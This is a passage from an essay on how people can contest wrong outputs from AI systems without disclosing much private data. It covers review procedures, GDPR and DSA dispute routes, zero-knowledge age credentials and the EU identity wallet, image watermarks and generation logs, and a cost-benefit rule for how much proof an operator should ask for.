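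A more basic limit is that changing the inputs shows what a system responds to but cannot establish what happened. Lipps could not have proved that she was in Tennessee by submitting altered photographs of her face, and Holmen could not have disproved a murder by rewording his question. The method is therefore better suited to disputes about whether a system used an improper reason than to disputes about a false fact.

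An accused person could weaken the evidence for a false fact without disclosing anything new. For example, a student could ask the university to run its detector on an essay it already holds, which she wrote by hand in a supervised exam. If the detector flagged that essay too, the panel would have good reason to distrust its result on her coursework.

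## Ways to contest that require less disclosure

Many operators already hold evidence that could help settle a dispute, as the university did with its old exam essay. Operators that don't can change when they ask for proof, who reads it and how long anyone keeps it. Digital credentials and watermarks could also replace some of the documents.

### Changing the procedure

| Design | What the person still reveals, and to whom | What it cannot settle | How someone could abuse it |
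|---|---|---|---|
| The operator searches its own records first | Nothing new | Cases in which it has no relevant record | The operator treats the dispute as a reason to search everything it holds |
| Penalties wait until the person has answered | The same documents, to the operator, but with time to choose them | Whether the accusation is true | A guilty person uses the delay |
| Staff view documents and keep no copy | The whole document, to one employee | A later argument about what the document showed | The employee secretly takes a photograph, or a forger has to fool only one person |
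| The person chooses among several kinds of proof | The item she minds least, to the operator | Cases in which she has none of the items | A dishonest person picks the item that is easiest to fake |
| A representative or neutral reviewer reads the evidence | The evidence to the reviewer, and only a conclusion to the operator | Cases in which the operator has a right to test the evidence itself | The reviewer leaks the evidence or favours whoever pays |

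A search of existing records intrudes least when it answers a narrow question. To find out whether a mother was working in the UK, HMRC only needs to check whether an employer paid her between March and June. Software could return a yes or no without showing an official her salary. If the answer is no, the official has learned very little and should not count the result against her, since the mother may be self-employed or at home with a baby.

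HMRC now asks parents to respond before it suspends their payments. In the same way, a university could leave a student's results on her transcript until she has responded. Waiting suits decisions that penalise the affected person, but it would hurt the teacher in the deepfake, because the picture would stay online until the man who posted it replied.

If staff only view a document, the operator has no copy for anyone to steal. An employee who checked a shopper's passport on a video call could record the date, the type of document and whether her face matched the photo. The shopper should get a copy of this record so that she doesn't have to show her passport again if the operator loses its own.

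Letting people choose their proof helps because the same document can be harmless for one person and dangerous for another. But each item on the list has to be convincing by itself. If HMRC accepted either a payslip or a neighbour's letter, dishonest claimants would all send letters. The operator also has to avoid drawing conclusions from which item a person chooses. If officials suspected everyone who sent a school letter instead of bank statements, parents would soon feel obliged to send the statements, as Peppet's argument about unravelling predicts. To prevent this, one employee could check the item and tell the decision maker only that it was sufficient.

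### Representatives and dispute bodies

According to Lyons and colleagues, an appeal scheme has to settle who may contest, the affected person or a representative. Under Article 80 of the GDPR, a person can authorise a non-profit group that works on data protection to complain or go to court for them, as Holmen did with noyb. The group then knows everything relevant about the person, and the operator usually still needs a name to find the data.

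Article 80 also lets EU countries allow such groups to act without anyone's authorisation. In *Meta Platforms Ireland v vzbv* (2022), the CJEU held that a group suing on this basis does not have to identify a particular affected person beforehand. A group could therefore challenge a university's routine demand for browsing histories without any student coming forward. But it could not claim compensation for the students or clear any of them of cheating.

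Article 21 of the Digital Services Act lets users take an online platform's moderation decision to an independent body certified by a national regulator, whether the platform removed their post or refused to remove someone else's. Users pay little or nothing, and the body normally has 90 days to decide, but the platform does not have to follow its decision. According to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases. People tend to appeal when they think they have a good case, so platforms are probably wrong much less often than that overall.

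A dispute body does not necessarily reduce disclosure. For the teacher, it would add another group of strangers who look at the picture, and 90 days is far too long. A reviewer would help more in a benefits dispute, where the documents are private and the question is simple. The reviewer could read a claimant's bank statements and tell the office only whether she lives in the country. The office would reasonably want to catch careless reviewers, perhaps by having a second reviewer repeat a sample of cases. A reviewer who handled thousands of cases would also hold thousands of people's bank statements, which thieves would want, so the reviewer should delete each claimant's statements once the time for an appeal has passed.

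### How to prove one is over 18

Some facts can be proved without showing a document to anyone. Take the 24-year-old from the Discord example, whom face-scanning software classified as a child. She could upload her driving licence, but ISRG's *Zero Knowledge Proofs from Credentials*, by engineers at the non-profit Internet Security Research Group, warns that such uploads may leak. With a digital credential she could instead do the following:

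1. A government office that already knows her birth date acts as the issuer. For each fact about her, such as her name or birth date, it generates a random number called a salt and computes a hash of the fact and the salt together. (Unlike the image hashes that platforms use to find copies, this kind of hash changes completely if the input changes at all.)
2. The issuer signs the list of hashes with a secret key. She keeps the signed list on her phone, along with the facts and salts.
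3. When a website asks for her birth date, the phone sends the signed list, the date and the salt for the date.
4. The website recomputes the hash, finds it in the list, and checks the signature with a key that the issuer has published.

This is called selective disclosure. The website learns her birth date but not her name, because it cannot work backwards from the other hashes. The salts are essential because a century contains only about 36,500 possible birth dates, and without a salt anyone could quickly hash them all and see which one matched.

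The website still learns her exact birth date when it needs to know only that she is an adult. A zero-knowledge proof removes this excess by showing that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Her phone would prove that it holds a date *d*, a salt *s* and a signed list *L* for which three things are true:

- the issuer's signature on *L* is valid
- *L* contains *H*(*s*, *d*), where *H* is the hash function
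- *d* is at least 18 years ago

The phone sends none of *d*, *s* or *L*. In a simple version of such a proof, the website sends random challenges about the calculation, and the phone disguises each answer with fresh random numbers so that the answers reveal nothing about her. A phone without a valid credential could prepare for some challenges but not all. If it had a one in two chance of passing each challenge, its chance of passing 40 in a row would be 1/2⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. Practical systems compress this exchange into a single message.

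The zero-knowledge proof also makes her harder to track because it looks different each time. With selective disclosure, she presents the same signed list every time, so two websites that compared records could tell that they had dealt with the same person. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains this risk in *Digital identity wallets* (2025). Issuing many credentials and using each only once would reduce the risk, but it makes the system more complicated to run.

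Neither method proves who is holding the phone. Reviery's *None of the EU wallet’s eighteen ID fields says you’re over 18* (2026) quotes the threat model for the EU's age-checking app, which rates a child using an adult's phone as a medium risk even after all precautions: "No app can fully distinguish family members who share credentials." A violent partner who knows her passcode could impersonate her, much as he could photograph her passport.

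### The EU identity wallet in late 2026

EU law requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by 24 December 2026. The wallet is a free, optional phone app for credentials like these. Most states will be late, and only three of the 27 had delivered a wallet by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). In early December a Latvian official, Gatis Ozols, said practically no country would meet the deadline, and Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reports that the European Commission was still developing the certification requirements.

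The wallet's official identity data also has no field for being over 18. Reviery found 18 fields, the closest being the full birth date, and traced the removal of an earlier age field to September 2025. Adults will instead need a separate proof-of-age credential, either in a national wallet or in its own app. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2026/1035* (2026) advises that age checks should return only "true" or "false" by default and that their safeguards should include zero-knowledge proofs. Denmark has offered an age proof since June, and the Commission expects the rest of the EU to have one by the end of the year.

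The age credential has better privacy protection than the wallet. By December 2025 the Commission had not adopted zero-knowledge proofs for the wallet, reportedly because current phones are too limited, the technology is immature and standards are lacking. The EDPS would rather delay the wallet than launch it without full privacy protection. Failing that, it wants a design that makes the proofs easy to add later. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) reports similar warnings from digital rights groups, who fear the wallet could make Europeans easier to track.

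People who contest AI outputs could use the wallet instead of sending passport copies. A shopper in France who disputed a face match could send only her certified portrait, if her wallet included one, without revealing her passport number or place of birth. But the wallet will also make it easier for operators to request more than they need, which the EDPS calls "over-asking". Organisations must register what information they may request, but they don't have to send that list to the wallet with each request unless a member state requires it. People may also be less likely to question a request for six documents if they can send them all with one tap than if they have to gather them by hand.

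Easy proofs could also encourage lawmakers to require more of them. Barnett (2026) reports in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets* that about half of US states already have some kind of online age verification law. Even a proof that reveals only a person's age excludes adults who have no credential or no suitable phone.

### Why a credential cannot prove a denial

A credential can prove only what its issuer knows. A registry office can certify when someone was born, but no office can certify that she stole nothing, because none observes everything she does. A criminal record certificate comes closest, but it shows only that the register contains no conviction.

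People can still use credentials to prove a fact that rules out an accusation. Suppose Angela Lipps's bank had signed each of her card payments. She could then have proved from her phone that somebody used her card in a Tennessee shop within a few hours of each theft in Fargo, without revealing that she was buying cigarettes. It would still have been unclear who was holding the card. The bank would also have had to sign the records before anyone accused her, and police in another state would have had to accept them.

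Selective disclosure has a further weakness when the accusation concerns something hidden. A claimant accused of having undeclared income could prove that her account received her wages but leave out other deposits. To rule those out, the bank would have to certify that its list of deposits was complete. She could then prove that all deposits over six months totaled less than some limit, without revealing anything else about them. The office still would not learn whether she had an account at another bank.

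For Holmen, even a credential showing that his sons are alive would bring them into the dispute. It would be much better if OpenAI had to withdraw an accusation for which it has no source.

### Showing that an image is synthetic

The teacher does not need to prove that the picture of her is fake to have it removed, but she may need to if her headteacher asks about it or she sues for defamation. Evidence from the image or from the company that made it could help her prove it's fake without offering a real picture of her body.

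| Tool | What she reveals | What it cannot show | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark: a faint pattern that the generator adds to the pixels | The fake image, to whoever runs the detector | That an unmarked image is real | Adding a watermark to a genuine photograph to discredit it |
| Provenance record: a signed history attached to the file | The file and its history | Anything, once a screenshot or upload has removed the record | Signing a false history with a stolen key |
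| Generation log: the company's record of requests and outputs | The image or its hash, to the company | Anything about images from other companies' tools or from software on a private computer | Searching for images of somebody else |

A watermark can be strong evidence when a detector finds one. Suppose a generator hides a pattern of 48 ones and zeros in each image, and the detector reports a watermark only if at least 41 of them match. In an unmarked image, each position has an even chance of matching, so the chance of a false report is the number of ways to get 41 or more matches divided by 2⁴⁸, or about one in three million. The detector would probably flag none of many thousands of genuine photographs.

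Failing to find a watermark means much less. The image's generator may not add one, or somebody may have removed it. Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo showed in 2025 that their software, UnMarker, could remove watermarks without access to the detector. The most resistant watermark they tested survived in only 43% of images. Platforms also make poor use of the marks that remain. When Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on several large platforms as a test in 2025, the platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them. The teacher could be hurt if people came to expect a watermark in every fake, because her headteacher might take a missing one as a sign that the picture was genuine.

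Finding a watermark also does not prove that the body is not hers. Someone could use a generator to change the wallpaper in a real intimate photograph, and the result might carry the same watermark as a fully generated image. For the same reason, a man accused of sharing a genuine photograph could pass it through a generator and claim that it had always been fake. A generation log could distinguish these cases because it may contain the user's uploaded picture as well as the output. In the Grok suit, such a log could show that a user uploaded a clothed photograph and asked for a bikini.

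Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026, but the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. The makers of the worst tools have little reason to obey, and anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the marking off.

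The Act does not require image companies to keep generation logs for the people their images depict. A general duty to do so would seriously harm privacy, because companies would store everyone's prompts and photographs in case somebody complained. Keeping only a hash of each output for a limited period would reveal far less. The teacher's device could send a hash of the deepfake, and the company could confirm that its system had produced a matching image on a certain date. The company would have no copy of the uploaded photograph, so it could not settle the case of the changed wallpaper. Losing that evidence seems acceptable in most disputes. The company would also need to limit searches, or anyone could use them to find out which app a classmate's picture came from.

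### What people want from a review

These designs assume that people care about how much they have to disclose, but researchers studying how people contest AI have mostly asked about fairness. For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes to tourists. Nine of the rentals were in the Netherlands and seven in Spain. The participants were evenly divided among low, medium and high knowledge of AI.

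Each participant read an invented news story about software that flags possible illegal holiday rentals, based on a system that Amsterdam had planned but not deployed by January 2024. They then read a letter that warned them of a future penalty, invited them to phone the municipality with their arguments, and told them they could ask how it had reached the decision. In the interviews, participants wanted to make sense of the decision together with officials and relied on support from others, which suggests that people do not contest decisions alone.

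That finding complicates the case for minimal disclosure. A flagged host who asks a neighbour to help with an appeal has to tell the neighbour about the accusation, and some people will gladly give up that privacy for company. Replacing the phone call with an automated proof might protect their documents but leave them feeling that nobody had listened.

In another part of the dissertation, 267 people recruited online judged an imaginary loan decision. Yurrita Semperena varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to appeal. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer, but human oversight had no clear effect. A later study in the dissertation did find that human involvement improved perceived fairness, and that people also cared about who the decision makers were and where the data came from.

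None of these experiments varied the documents an appeal required, so they don't show how much privacy people would give up for a fairer review. The participants also faced no real penalty, and they could promise a bank statement in an imaginary dispute without having to disclose one. The dedication mentions people who "made a conscious decision not to speak up". A useful next experiment would offer the same appeal to two groups, ask one for bank statements and the other for a yes-or-no proof, and count how many people in each group go ahead.

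### Asking for less proof without helping fraudsters

Operators can fairly object that requiring less proof also helps people who lie. How much this matters depends on what those people would gain from a successful lie. Let *p* be the probability that a claim is genuine, *L* the loss from granting a false claim, and *H* the harm from refusing a genuine one. The expected loss from granting the claim is (1 − *p*)*L*, and the expected harm from refusing it is *pH*, so the operator should grant it whenever *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *H*).

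If refusing a genuine claim does nine times as much harm as granting a false one, the operator should grant any claim with more than a 10% chance of being genuine. If the ratio is reversed, it needs to be at least 90% sure the claim is genuine. More documents can raise its confidence, but every honest person has to give up some privacy to provide them, so the operator should request them only when they could change the decision.

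| Remedy | Can the operator undo a mistake? | Proof that seems reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Hide an image while a reviewer looks at it | Yes, usually within days | A statement, and where the image is |
| Mark a record as disputed | Yes | An explanation of what is wrong |
| Continue a benefit for another month | Mostly, by recovering the money | A reply to the letter |
| Close a fraud inquiry | Partly, by reopening it | One convincing item that rules out the accusation |
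| Pay substantial compensation | Rarely | Evidence of the harm, with limits on who may read it |
| Release a person's file | No | A careful identity check |

A file costs almost nothing to send, but nobody can make an impostor forget what was in it.

Strict checks also produce errors. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 requests to hide sexual images, of which 50 are false. Requiring a passport might stop 40 of the false requests but also deter 100 of the 950 real victims. The check would prevent 40 lawful pictures from being hidden for a few days, but 100 sexual images would stay online without the consent of the people shown. In this hypothetical case, the check does more harm than good. A platform that received mostly false requests could reach the opposite conclusion, so platforms should measure both kinds of error before they add a check.

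Repeated abuse is harder to deal with, because even a remedy that is a small burden once becomes a large one when somebody requests it thousands of times. The platform needs to recognise the same person without necessarily knowing who she is. The EDPS describes credentials that can generate a separate pseudonym for each organisation. Roughly, her phone combines a secret number with the platform's name to produce a code that stays the same whenever she writes to that platform but differs everywhere else. If 300 false notices arrived under one code in a week, the platform could stop automatically acting on notices with that code, and ask for a name only if it wanted to investigate. People without a wallet would need another way to send a notice, and the abuser might use that instead.

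Fraudsters can also exploit temporary remedies. An extra month of child benefit gives an honest parent time to find her documents, but a gang with ten thousand invented claimants may want only that month's money. A benefits office could guard against this by checking more carefully when someone first claims, before any accusation, but it would then have to ask every new claimant for some proof, including the great majority whom no system would ever have flagged.
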